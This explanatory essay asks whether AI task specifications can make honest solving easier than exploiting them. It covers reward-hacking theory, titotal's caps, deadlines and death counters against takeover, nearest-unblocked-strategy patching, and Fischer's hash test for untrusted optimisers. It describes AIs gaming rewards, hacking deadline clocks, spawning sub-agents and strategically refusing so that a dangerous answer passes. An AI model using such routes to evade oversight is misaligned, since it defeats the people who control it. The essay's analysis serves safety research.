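# Can a problem be specified so that solving it is easier than exploiting it?

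## The question, and how difficulty is measured

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of a task without achieving what the person who set the task wanted. For example, a pupil who copies the homework gets the marks without learning anything. Computer programs that learn by trial and error to score well on a test also do this. One response is to close every gap in the test, and another is to leave some gaps open but make doing the task easier than exploiting them.

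In a well-known case, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards whatever earns more of a numerical reward. Rewarding only finished stacks failed, because random movements almost never produce one, so they added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and for lifting it. In one version, the arm flipped the brick over and collected the lifting reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a review from the AI company DeepMind that drew on around 60 such cases, explain that the formula measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which is in the air when the brick lies upside down. The finished system did learn to stack the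 bricks, succeeding from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

### Accepted outputs and intended outputs

The *specification* is everything that determines whether an output passes: the instructions, the reward, the tests, the judge, and the environment in which they run. The *verifier* is the program, person or model that accepts or rejects the output. Let $A$ be the set of outputs that the specification accepts, and $G$ the set of outputs that do what the designer meant. An *intended solution* is in both sets, $A \cap G$, while an *exploit* is in $A$ but not in $G$. A *loophole* is a gap in the specification that allows exploits, and one loophole can allow many. If the specification gives a score instead of a pass or fail, $A$ can be the set of outputs that score above a chosen threshold.

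Loopholes need not be in the reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. They count the choice of training environment as part of the specification for this reason. (They also concede that no objective line separates this kind of thing from welcome ingenuity.)

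The *solving difficulty* of a problem is the amount of search, computation or learning needed to reach an intended solution, and its *exploit difficulty* is the amount needed to reach an exploit. A designer who can't remove the exploits can still hope to keep them harder to reach than an intended solution.

### Why designers fall back on hardness

Getting rid of the exploits would be better. Skalse, Howe and colleagues worked out how much that requires when the specification is a reward function, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Reward hacking here means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

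Some notation first. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state the agent may find itself in, the probability of each action. Its value under a reward function $R$ is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits weighing less. Let $R_1$ be what the designer truly cares about and $R_2$ the proxy they actually write down. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with $J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')$ and $J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true value. Two kinds of proxy escape for dull reasons: a trivial one, which gives every policy the same value, and an equivalent one, which ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

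The paper's first theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set, every proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward is hackable on it. (A set is open, roughly, if every small enough adjustment to a policy's probabilities gives another policy in the set.) Value is linear in the visit counts, so the policies that tie with a given policy on true value lie on a flat surface, and those that tie with it on the proxy lie on another. If the surfaces differ, they cross, and policies in a wedge between them are better on the proxy but worse on the true reward. An open set extends in every direction from each of its policies, so it includes some policies in that wedge. Restricting the set to good policies doesn't help, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best still contain an open set, as do the nearly deterministic ones.

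Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner asks only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy gives 1 for each of those rooms and 0 for the kitchen. This proxy is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no choice that scores higher on it has a lower true value. If the owner asks only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic (true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, then scores 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.5 on average, while always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic 40% of the time, scores 0.4 but has a true value of 1.4.

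Without coins, the robot has just eight policies, and a second, more positive theorem applies to finite sets of policies. For any true reward and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one straight line, there is a proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies the straight-line condition, which the original statement omitted. With only two policies, for example, no such proxy exists, because any proxy must rank them correctly, in reverse or as equal, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. The correction is minor and does not affect the first theorem.

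I would not rely on the second theorem in practice, because its proof builds the proxy from the true reward. The proof moves continuously from the true reward towards its negative and stops as soon as two policies of different true value score the same. The result is the true ranking with a tie in it. A designer who could do this would already have the true reward and would not need a proxy. The theorem gives no assurance about a proxy written by hand or learned from human ratings. It also stops applying once the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, as the coin-tossing robot did.

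A faulty simulator is no safer than a faulty reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the counterpart of the first theorem for two models of how the world responds to actions, but finds no counterpart of the second. It also gives two bounds on the size of a reversal, the simpler of which grows with the square of the effective planning horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most $\delta$ (in total variation distance), this bound allows a reversal of about $100\delta$ at a horizon of 10 steps and $10{,}000\delta$ at 100 steps.

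All of this relies on a demanding definition, under which one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however unlikely the search is to find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably too strict. A robot learning to wash dishes won't discover a policy that solves climate change, yet such a policy counts against the dishwashing reward because it scores low on the proxy and high on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues later offered a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward on some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A misranked pair is therefore no longer enough to make a proxy hackable.

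Skalse and colleagues conclude that anyone who optimises a reward has to prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation. If misranked policies nearly always exist, hacking depends on whether the optimisation reaches them, and therefore on how hard they are to find.

### Four measures of difficulty

"Hard to find" can mean several things. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure how small a target a process hits:

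$$\text{bits}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

An outcome that one random try in a million would match scores about 20 bits. A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives every accepted output the same score, so comparing the difficulty of solving and exploiting requires treating intended solutions and exploits as separate targets. If intended solutions score 30 bits and exploits score 20, random sampling produces about a thousand exploits ($2^{10}$) for every intended solution.

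Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is a different idea. It is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that prints a given string. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. No program can compute this length for every string, so people work with estimates.

Difficulty can also be measured by counting the steps a computer needs to find the output or, when the verifier can't be inspected, the number of queries to it. This measure depends on which instances of the problem are meant. A problem is *worst-case* hard if it is hard on at least some instances, and *average-case* hard if it is hard on typical ones. The two can differ widely, as they do for finding a factor of a large number. Half of all whole numbers are even, and most of the rest have some other small factor, so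 the task is usually easy for a number drawn at random. But nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers to split the product of two large random primes. A designer who relies on exploits being hard needs average-case hardness on the tasks the system will actually meet, because exploits that are proven worst-case hard can still be easy on almost every task. Even with average-case hardness, exploits might be easy on 1% of tasks, and a system that does 10,000 tasks would then meet about 100 of those. If there are several loopholes, the difficulty of exploiting the problem is the difficulty of using the easiest one.

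The last measure is how readily training reaches the behaviour, which depends at least as much on the training as on the behaviour. In brick-stacking experiments by Popov and colleagues, changes to the training made stacking easier to learn, although a stacked pair of bricks took just as long to describe. When the arm was rewarded only for success and both bricks started on the table, it never learned to stack. The researchers then started practice episodes at random points along the path of an already trained controller. With the same reward, every training run produced a reliable policy within a million steps, which is under an hour of experience on 16 simulated robots. They also changed the learning algorithm on an easier version of the task, with the brick already in the gripper. The standard method, which updates its network once per step, showed no progress after a million steps, but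 with 40 updates per step the first successes came after 200,000 steps.

These measures can rank the same two tasks in opposite order. In the discussion beneath *Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter named Toby compared outputting ten million identical bits with outputting ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two outputs satisfy the first task, so hitting that target takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization, one short of the maximum. Vastly more outputs satisfy the second, yet it takes far more work, while a few lines of code do the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who sees the pattern, and that it is harder for a searcher making random guesses against a tester it can't see inside. I think both are right, Toby about the work needed to produce a solution and Yudkowsky about the size of the target.

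The same disagreement can arise inside one specification. Suppose the task is to find a 1,000-bit string that solves a puzzle. One string in $2^{30}$ (about a billion) solves it, and the solutions are scattered at random. The verifier has a bug and also accepts the string of 1,000 zeros.

| Measure | Intended solution | Exploit | Easier route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 30 bits | 1,000 bits | intended |
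| Description length | about 970 bits for a typical solution | about 120 bits (one line of code) | exploit |
| Queries, guessing at random | about 1 billion | about $2^{1000}$ | intended |
| Training, from a policy that starts with 99% zeros | about 1 billion tries | about 23,000 tries | exploit |

In the last row, a policy that picks zero with probability 0.99 at each place prints all zeros with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If it started at 50% instead, it would be guessing at random, and the row would favour the intended solution. (A short program can also find an intended solution by testing strings one after another, but it has to contain the puzzle's rules and run about a billion tests.) So a designer who shows that exploits are rare has not yet shown that a learning system will miss them, because the measure of difficulty has to fit the search the system actually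 carries out.

### Relative and absolute hardness

Using a single measure of effort, $C_h$ is the effort needed to solve the problem honestly, $C_e$ is the effort needed to exploit it, and $B$ is the most effort the system can make. *Relative hardness* means that $C_e > C_h$, and *absolute hardness* means that $C_e > B$.

Relative hardness does its job in a search that stops at the first accepted output, though even there it gives odds and no guarantee. Take a search that draws candidates at random until one passes, and let the two costs be the average number of draws needed to hit each kind. The accepted output is then an exploit with probability

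$$\frac{C_h}{C_h+C_e}.$$

An exploit ten times as costly as the honest route still comes first one time in eleven.

Making the honest solution easier than the exploit can also work when effort counts against the score. Suppose the honest solution scores 90 and takes 100 units of computation, while the exploit scores 100 and takes 1,000. If each unit reduces the score by $\lambda$, the honest solution comes out ahead when $900\lambda > 10$, or $\lambda$ is above about 0.011. (Above 0.9, both net scores are negative, so the best choice is to do nothing.) With $\lambda = 0$, a maximiser with 1,000 units available chooses the exploit because it scores higher, even though it takes ten times as much computation.

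The flipped brick is probably the opposite case. In the reward table that Popov and colleagues published, a finished stack earns 1.0 and a grasp 0.25. If the earlier version used similar values, flipping the brick earned less than stacking it, and the arm settled on flipping because it was so much easier to find. More search would have helped there, but it makes things worse when the exploit earns more reward than the task.

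If an exploit is hard enough to find in absolute terms, even a maximiser will miss it, but only until its budget grows large enough. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so a specification can look sound only because the agents tried on it were weak. Skalse and colleagues cite an example from Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, in which better-tuned optimisation discovered a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. They also cite training curves on which proxy and true reward rise together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Good behaviour early in training is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour under a larger budget. If finding an exploit takes a thousand times today's budget, ten doublings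 are enough to reach it.

### A toy model of the crossing

Relative hardness can also disappear without any change in the system, because the task gets harder. Suppose a task of difficulty $d$ takes $2^d$ units of effort to solve honestly, while the exploit takes 1,000 units at any difficulty. From $d = 10$ onward, the exploit takes less effort. It is reasonable to assume a fixed effort when the loophole is in the grading rather than the task. For example, if the grader reads height from the wrong face of a brick, that error is no harder to exploit when the designer wants a tower of ten bricks than when they want two. How many real tasks follow this pattern is an empirical question, and measured hack rates in language models provide some evidence.

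The honest route has a difficulty of 512 at $d=9$, which is lower than the exploit's, and 1,024 at $d=10$, which is higher. A search that always takes the easiest route therefore switches entirely from the honest route to the exploit between those two levels. For the random search above, which stops at the first accepted output, the share of exploits rises gradually, from 3% at $d=5$ to 34% at $d=9$, 51% at $d=10$ and 89% at $d=13$. Exploits therefore appear well before they become easier than the honest route, but a designer who tests only on easy tasks will see few of them.

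The outcome also depends on the system's budget. A system with 800 units can do the task honestly at $d=9$ but can take neither route at $d=10$, so it fails safely. A system with 2,000 units can take either route at $d=10$, but only the exploit at $d=11$, where the honest route requires 2,048 units.

Suppose the designer makes the exploit take a thousand times more effort, raising it from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The crossing moves up ten levels, to between $d=19$ (where an honest solution takes 524,288) and $d=20$ (1,048,576). Making the exploit's effort grow with the task's difficulty works better. If it starts at 1,000 and rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ per level, the crossing again falls between 19 and 20. If it doubles with each level, as the effort of an honest solution does, the two never cross.

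## Adding limits and penalties to make loopholes cost more

The most direct way to make a loophole harder to use is to add conditions to the task. *Chaining the evil genie* (titotal, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a few well-chosen conditions would make even a very capable AI's goal far safer. The conditions are meant to prevent an extreme exploit, in which an AI asked to make paperclips or cure cancer subjugates humanity to secure resources and stop anyone from switching it off.

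### The argument for more constraints

Discussions of this danger often begin with a newcomer proposing the goal "maximise paperclips without displeasing humans" and a critic answering that the AI could inject everyone with a drug that makes them feel pleased. The newcomer forbids injections, the critic suggests knockout gas, and after a few more rounds they give up. titotal thinks that giving up tacitly assumes the *unbeatability hypothesis*, which holds that the probability of a successful AI takeover stays high however many constraints people add. If the hypothesis is false, the exchange is more like debugging, and it makes sense to keep going. To illustrate, the chance of a takeover might fall from 99% under the first wording to 90% under the second and 80% under the third.

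The case against the hypothesis has four steps:

1. Taking over the world without constraints requires some level of capability X, and doing it within a given set of constraints requires a higher level Y.
2. Designers can add enough constraints to put Y far above X, and above the level of anything people would call artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person across most tasks.
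3. Smarter systems are harder to build, so early AGIs will probably fall below Y.
4. Constraints can therefore make a takeover by an early AGI very unlikely.

To support step 2, titotal remarks that someone who could train for a marathon still couldn't run one in under two hours with broken legs.

This is a claim of absolute hardness, and it stops holding when systems reach Y. titotal thinks an AI is unlikely to improve itself from X to Y within days or weeks, and adds that constraints could also slow self-improvement. titotal also makes a relative claim: a takeover only has to be hard enough that the AI prefers some other plan. That plan may not be the intended one. In titotal's example, an AI flees to another galaxy to pursue its goals in peace, which is harmless but produces no paperclips for the owner.

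### Caps, deadlines and a death counter

titotal's first device is a bounded goal. An AI with a paperclip factory and the goal of building exactly one paperclip gains nothing from conquering the world. The cap does not make conquest any harder. It lowers the payoff.

Suppose an honest plan reaches the cap with probability $p$, while a takeover reaches it with probability $q$ and otherwise yields nothing. An AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips then prefers the takeover only if $q > p$. If the honest plan works 99.9% of the time, the takeover has to be more reliable than that. Without a cap, a successful takeover yields far more paperclips than the honest plan. titotal estimates that a cap of a trillion paperclips cuts the expected payoff of a takeover by about 50 orders of magnitude. At that ratio, an AI with no cap would prefer a takeover with one chance in $10^{49}$ of succeeding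 to a guaranteed trillion paperclips.

The assumption that a failed takeover yields nothing matters because it often won't hold once the paperclips exist. Nate Soares illustrated this problem with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom from *Fantasia* in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk he gave as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Even when it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, it can raise its expected score by fetching more water in case there is a leak.

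Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* explains why a deadline alone does not solve this. If the broom has until 1 pm, it keeps pouring until 1 pm, because its camera or memory might be faulty and the probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1. A threshold does stop it. If any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron is acceptable, the broom can pick one, carry it out and do nothing more. But flooding the whole workshop also passes the threshold. The threshold turns a maximiser into a searcher that can stop at the first acceptable plan, so making the honest plan easier to find does help. titotal recommends the same rewording, from "maximise the probability" to "over Y%", but does not discuss the broom's problem.

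The second device is a time limit, such as asking an AI to make as many paperclips as possible in one minute. An AI that could build a swarm of self-replicating machines probably couldn't do so in a minute. A limit also leaves less time for deception, because a system with a month to run can't spend 20 years hiding and gaining strength. A takeover still requires the same effort, but the AI has less time for it. As titotal notes, the intended task must therefore take less time than the takeover, and designers may have to split a long task into pieces.

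That condition is reasonable when the exploit is world conquest and the task is a small job, but it often fails for ordinary loopholes. If a trick that fools the grader takes less time than solving the problem honestly, a time limit set between the two allows only the trick.

The third device is a counter of human deaths. The AI earns a point for a paperclip only if it has caused no deaths, and saving lives never lowers the count, so no gain can make up for a death. With an ordinary penalty, the AI's score is $u-\mu R$, where $u$ is the reward for the task, $R$ the harm done and $\mu$ the weight on harm. If $u$ has no upper limit, a large enough gain in $u$ outweighs any fixed amount of harm.

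The counter makes a takeover much harder, because the AI has to subjugate everyone without one fatal accident. If it tries to keep seven billion brains in jars, at least one operation will go wrong, and if it sends drones after people, someone will die in a fall while fleeing. An AI that runs a paperclip factory as intended doesn't need to disable an army, so the counter mostly makes the exploit harder.

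| Constraint | Difficulty of a takeover | Payoff of a takeover | Effect on the honest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on quantity | unchanged | much lower | none below the cap |
| Deadline | same effort, less time for it | lower, since later gains don't count | impossible if the task is slow |
| Spending limit | same effort, less money for it | unchanged | harder if money is tight |
| Death counter | much higher | zero if anyone dies | small, unless "caused" is read broadly |

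titotal concedes that each device has holes when used alone. An AI with a cap of a billion paperclips might hide and seize power to make sure that nobody interrupts it. An AI with a one-year limit might release self-replicating machines that carry on after it shuts down, and an AI with a death counter might slip away to a distant planet and develop a way to freeze everyone on Earth in time. The proposed remedy is to combine them: make up to a million paperclips within a year for less than 10,000 dollars, cause no human death even indirectly, and shorten no group's lives by more than ten years. Hiding for decades now breaks the deadline, and the machines would kill somebody. As for the freezing, titotal argues that the AI would have no reason to keep it up after the year ends.

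### Gaps in the constraints

That last reply is incomplete, because a deadline ends the AI's reason to act but does not undo what the AI has already done. A freeze that needs no upkeep would continue after the year ends. Arbital's article points out the same gap in the broom's instructions, which do not rule out destroying the world after 1 pm.

The combined specification also does little to prevent cheap exploits. It allows one cent per paperclip. If that is too little to make proper paperclips, the spending limit makes the intended task harder while still allowing bits of bent wire that the counting machine accepts. This is a limit on the scope of titotal's argument rather than an error, because the argument is about catastrophe and titotal acknowledges that a system safe in this sense could still do serious harm. But the argument can't show that doing the task is easier than exploiting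 it.

The constraints also need definitions, which may have their own loopholes. titotal admits that an AI might hack the computer clock that enforces its deadline, and suggests further constraints on how it interacts with the clock. Alternatively, something other than the AI could enforce the limit. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, requires an agreed scope for autonomous work, including a "shutdown timer" after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. It suggests recording the permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost in a form that the platform can enforce and audit. Exceeding the limit would then be harder, though still possible, because the AI would have to defeat the platform as well as misread a clock.

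For deaths, titotal says an imperfect definition is enough if it catches most of them. This is plausible for a takeover that would kill people in many different ways, but less reassuring if the AI can choose a method the definition misses. One proposed check triggers when an action has more than a 90% chance of killing someone, so an action with an 80% chance passes. A stricter threshold could block legitimate manufacturing, since a year of lorry deliveries might indirectly cause a fatal accident. Once the counter has been triggered, the AI also faces no further penalty for additional deaths.

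Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models includes "hard constraints", such as never helping to kill or disempower most of humanity. These also can't be offset by benefits elsewhere, because they rule out actions before any weighing begins. But they cover only what Claude itself knowingly does, or thinks it is quite likely doing, so it can always satisfy them by refusing. They don't require Claude to prevent such harms, and Claude could unknowingly contribute to one without breaking them. Anthropic accepts these gaps for the sake of predictability. titotal's counter covers more, including indirect deaths, but to obey it an AI has to predict the distant effects of everything it does.

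### Nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the main argument against patching. If an AI's goal makes some plan $X$ the best available and a designer adds a penalty to exclude it, the next-best plan is likely to be very similar to $X$ and just outside what the penalty covers.

He gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. With more computing power it starts planning to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, and when they penalise every listed drug, it considers inventing a new one. They forbid it to administer any drug by force, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run advertisements persuading people to take drugs voluntarily. After one more patch it goes back to taking out the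 rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Eventually it becomes too capable for anyone to edit, and finds that it could alter people's brains so that they produce opiates.

In this story, good behaviour after a patch shows only that the AI has not yet found the next exploit. The number of patches doesn't show how hard the specification is to exploit, because that depends only on the easiest loophole still open. If there are ten loopholes, with difficulties of 1,000, 1,010 and so on up to 1,090, closing nine of them makes the specification at most 9% harder to exploit.

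A commenter on titotal's post, Lumpyproletariat, adds that constraints fail together because the same people thought of them. If a wall of red bricks has a 50% chance of holding, adding a second wall of blue bricks doesn't cut the chance of a breach to 25%, since whatever gets through the first will probably get through the second. titotal replies that some constraints do make a task nearly impossible, such as a one-second limit on conquering medieval France, including preparation.

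Both have a point, because they are talking about different kinds of constraint. A ban on heroin rules out one method and leaves similar ones open, while a one-second limit applies to every method, including those nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger against lists of forbidden acts than against limits on time and money, as long as those limits hold. Even then, an AI may be able to have something else do the work. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI built to make little effort could still build a harder-working one. OpenAI's rules close that route with a specific ban on creating sub-agents without explicit authorisation.

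Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, an early AI program, designed fleets for a naval wargame. A comment beneath *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes Lenat's account. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders, and Eurisko suggested using warships, which could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers slowed down such swaps from 1982. According to Lenat, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed, and in one of them a damaged ship sank itself so as not to slow the fleet. This is a single case from a game, but it is some evidence that a patch can lower the difficulty of the easiest exploit instead of raising it.

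Yudkowsky limits his claim to cases where an AI searches for whatever best serves a goal, the domain is too rich to check exhaustively, and nobody has specified exactly what counts as good. Noughts and crosses is small enough to check completely, so banning the centre square leads to no surprising workarounds. Chess is too large for that, but a program can recognise checkmate exactly. Outside cases like these two games, he recommends listing what the AI may do instead of what it may not. OpenAI's list of permitted tools is a modest example.

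*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests a middle course, in which an AI learns the general rule behind individual prohibitions, or patches. If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and then a blue one, for example, it should ideally learn the general rule so that its owner doesn't have to forbid each colour in turn. The post leaves open whether an AI could learn most human restrictions this way without learning to manipulate the human instead.

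The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's article, agrees that maximising a goal with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", but he expects reasonable developers to try other designs. Yudkowsky replies that those designs may end up maximising something too.

### Lost usefulness and lower payoffs

Tight limits also restrict the good an AI can do. Mauricio, another commenter on titotal's post, objects that an AI considering only the next minute will be poor at long-term planning, and that one with only small goals can't solve problems nobody knows how to break into small pieces.

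titotal's answer is that even loose limits help. Few people need more than a trillion paperclips, and a time limit of 100 years would also remove most of the payoff of a takeover. This is a good reply for easy tasks. But a century leaves plenty of time for a takeover, so nearly all the protection has to come from the lower payoff, and that depends on $p$. If the honest plan has a 30% chance of meeting an ambitious goal, a takeover with a 40% chance is the better bet, cap or no cap. The cap protects best when the honest plan is almost sure to work.

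Limits and penalties protect only if the AI has the goal its designers wrote down. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that real systems will have many preferences, and that a single insatiable one makes the whole set insatiable. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could spend endless resources on checking the colour and guarding the car. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that training against excessive effort would produce only a superficial fix, and that companies would avoid it because persistent agents make more money. titotal expects lawsuits and regulation to push companies away from such agents.

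Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources. If an AI mainly wants a high reward for each task, developers could promise it nearly the maximum whenever they don't catch it undermining their control. Suppose they provide 99% of the maximum and the AI is 90% confident that they will keep their word. If it has no preferences that take more resources to satisfy, it should then attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above about 89%. Redwood warns that the AI might put less effort into its tasks, and that satisfying these preferences could leave more ambitious ones driving its behavior. The method also doesn't work for systems vastly more powerful than humanity, because their chance of success would exceed any such threshold.

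## Random constraints that rule out rare dangerous outputs

Conditions written by people tend to miss exploits their writers didn't think of. A random condition can't have that gap, because it doesn't depend on what the exploits look like. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a condition that rejects nearly all acceptable answers at random. If dangerous answers are rare enough among the acceptable ones, the condition will probably remove every dangerous answer and still leave some safe ones.

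The method is meant for an optimiser that is very good at finding outputs that pass a test but may have its own goal. If asked to design a machine, it might return a design that passes the test and also serves that goal. Even an accurate test doesn't prevent this, because the optimiser can choose among all the designs that pass.

### The hash test

Let $S$ be the set of outputs that are good enough to pass the designer's test, and $D$ the dangerous outputs within it. A hash function gives every possible output a number from 0 to $m-1$. The designer picks a hash function $h$ at random, shows it to the optimiser, and accepts an answer only if it is in $S$ and also in

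$$R=\{x : h(x)=0\}.$$

The designer checks an answer by running the original test and computing one hash, so nobody has to recognise a dangerous output. Fischer took the idea from the proof-of-work puzzles used in cryptocurrencies, in which computers compete to find data with a particular kind of hash.

The hash function needs to come from a *strongly universal* family, but it doesn't need to be cryptographic. In such a family, for any two different outputs $x$ and $y$, and any two values $a$ and $b$, the probability that $h(x)=a$ and $h(y)=b$ is exactly $1/m^2$. Each output therefore passes with probability $1/m$, and learning that one output passes doesn't change the probability that any other single output passes.

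For 100-bit outputs and $m=2^{40}$, 40 parity checks are enough. For each check, the designer tosses a coin for each of the 100 bit positions to decide whether to include it, and one more to decide whether the included bits must contain an even or odd number of ones. That takes 4,040 tosses, whereas choosing $R$ output by output would take a separate random decision for each of the $2^{100}$ outputs.

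The method can fail in two ways. A dangerous answer might pass, or no acceptable answer might pass. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances (the union bound), so

$$P(D\cap R\neq\emptyset)\le\sum_{x\in D}P(h(x)=0)=\frac{|D|}{m}.$$

For the other failure, let $N$ be the number of acceptable outputs that pass, which is $|S|/m$ on average. Each output adds 1 to $N$ with probability $1/m$, so it contributes a variance of $\frac{1}{m}(1-\frac{1}{m})$. Variances add up when every pair is independent, so the variance of $N$ is less than $|S|/m$. Chebyshev's inequality states that a quantity lies at a distance $t$ or more from its average with probability at most its variance divided by $t^2$. For $N$ to be zero, it has to lie $|S|/m$ below its average, and therefore

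$$P(S\cap R=\emptyset)\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}(N)}{(|S|/m)^2}<\frac{m}{|S|}.$$

Suppose $2^{20}$ (about a million) of the $2^{60}$ acceptable answers are dangerous, and $m=2^{40}$. Then each failure has probability at most $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and about a million acceptable answers survive.

This value of $m$, $\sqrt{|D|\,|S|}$, also minimises the sum of the two bounds. Both bounds then equal $\sqrt{|D|/|S|}$, so the protection depends only on the ratio of the two sets' sizes. Both can be below one in a thousand only if fewer than one in a million acceptable answers are dangerous. The risk also grows with repeated use. After a thousand requests, each with a new hash function, the bound on letting a dangerous answer through has risen to about one in a thousand.

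### When intended answers are the rare ones

By the same arithmetic, a random constraint works against the designer when exploits outnumber intended answers. Suppose a poor test accepts $2^{60}$ exploits and only $2^{20}$ intended answers. With $m=2^{40}$, the chance that any intended answer survives is at most one in a million, while about a million exploits remain. If no intended answer survives, even an honest optimiser can return only an exploit or nothing.

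| $m$ | Average survivors of $2^{20}$ rare outputs | Average survivors of $2^{60}$ common outputs | What the optimiser can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hash test) | $2^{20}$ | $2^{60}$ | either kind |
| $2^{10}$ | $2^{10}$ | $2^{50}$ | either kind |
| $2^{40}$ | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{20}$ | almost certainly only the common kind |
| $2^{60}$ | $2^{-40}$ | 1 | the common kind, or nothing |

No value of $m$ fixes this, because the hash keeps the same share of every set. A search that draws outputs at random needs $m$ times as many draws to find either kind, so their relative difficulty doesn't change. If one kind is rarer, the hash can make it infeasible to find while the other stays feasible, but with a weak automatic checker, the rarer kind may well be the intended one.

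Fischer expects dangerous answers to be rare because they have to serve the optimiser's hidden goal extremely well, and a result that good is rare by definition on Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation. Fischer expects $D$ to be many orders of magnitude smaller than $S$, since planning a takeover is incredibly difficult.

These sizes are counts of outputs, not distinct ideas. If a program can include a comment with 60 free bits, a single exploit has $2^{60}$ versions, and about a million of them pass a hash test with $m=2^{40}$. Safe programs can include comments too, so the ratio of safe to dangerous outputs may stay the same, but a designer who counted only distinct ideas would set $m$ far too low. Requiring all code to follow one standard form, as discussed in the comments on the post, would remove some of this variation.

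### Choosing m and dealing with refusals

A designer won't know either size exactly but has some room for error. In the example above, any $m$ from $2^{30}$ to $2^{50}$ keeps the probability of each failure below about one in a thousand. Fischer suggests estimating $|S|$ from similar problems, such as easier ones with known solutions, but admits that it isn't clear how to choose $m$ in practice.

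Random parity checks can also help count the solutions. As *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) explains, each check keeps about half of the solutions, so if solutions typically run out after about 60 checks, there were about $2^{60}$ of them. *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (2015) describes how to do this with SAT solvers, programs that search for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. The method gives approximate counts for industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. But the same tools can draw almost uniform samples of solutions, so a designer who can use them on the real problem has little need for an untrusted optimiser.

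The optimiser can show that $S$ is large by producing answers that pass a strict hash test, but its failure to produce them doesn't show that $S$ is small. *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (2013) describes the same asymmetry in interactive proofs, where a verifier questions a prover it doesn't trust. Goldwasser and Sipser's protocol for showing that a set is large needs only hashing. Fortnow's protocol for showing that a set is small assumes that the verifier already has a random member of the set that the prover doesn't know, which a designer still looking for a solution doesn't have.

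Refusals are dangerous for the same reason. Suppose the optimiser returns nothing at $m=2^{40}$, and the designer keeps halving $m$ and asking again. After 20 halvings, $m$ is $2^{20}$ and one dangerous answer passes on average. An optimiser could therefore get a dangerous answer through by returning nothing until then. Drawing a new hash function without lowering $m$ is much safer, since each draw adds at most a one-in-a-million chance that a dangerous answer passes.

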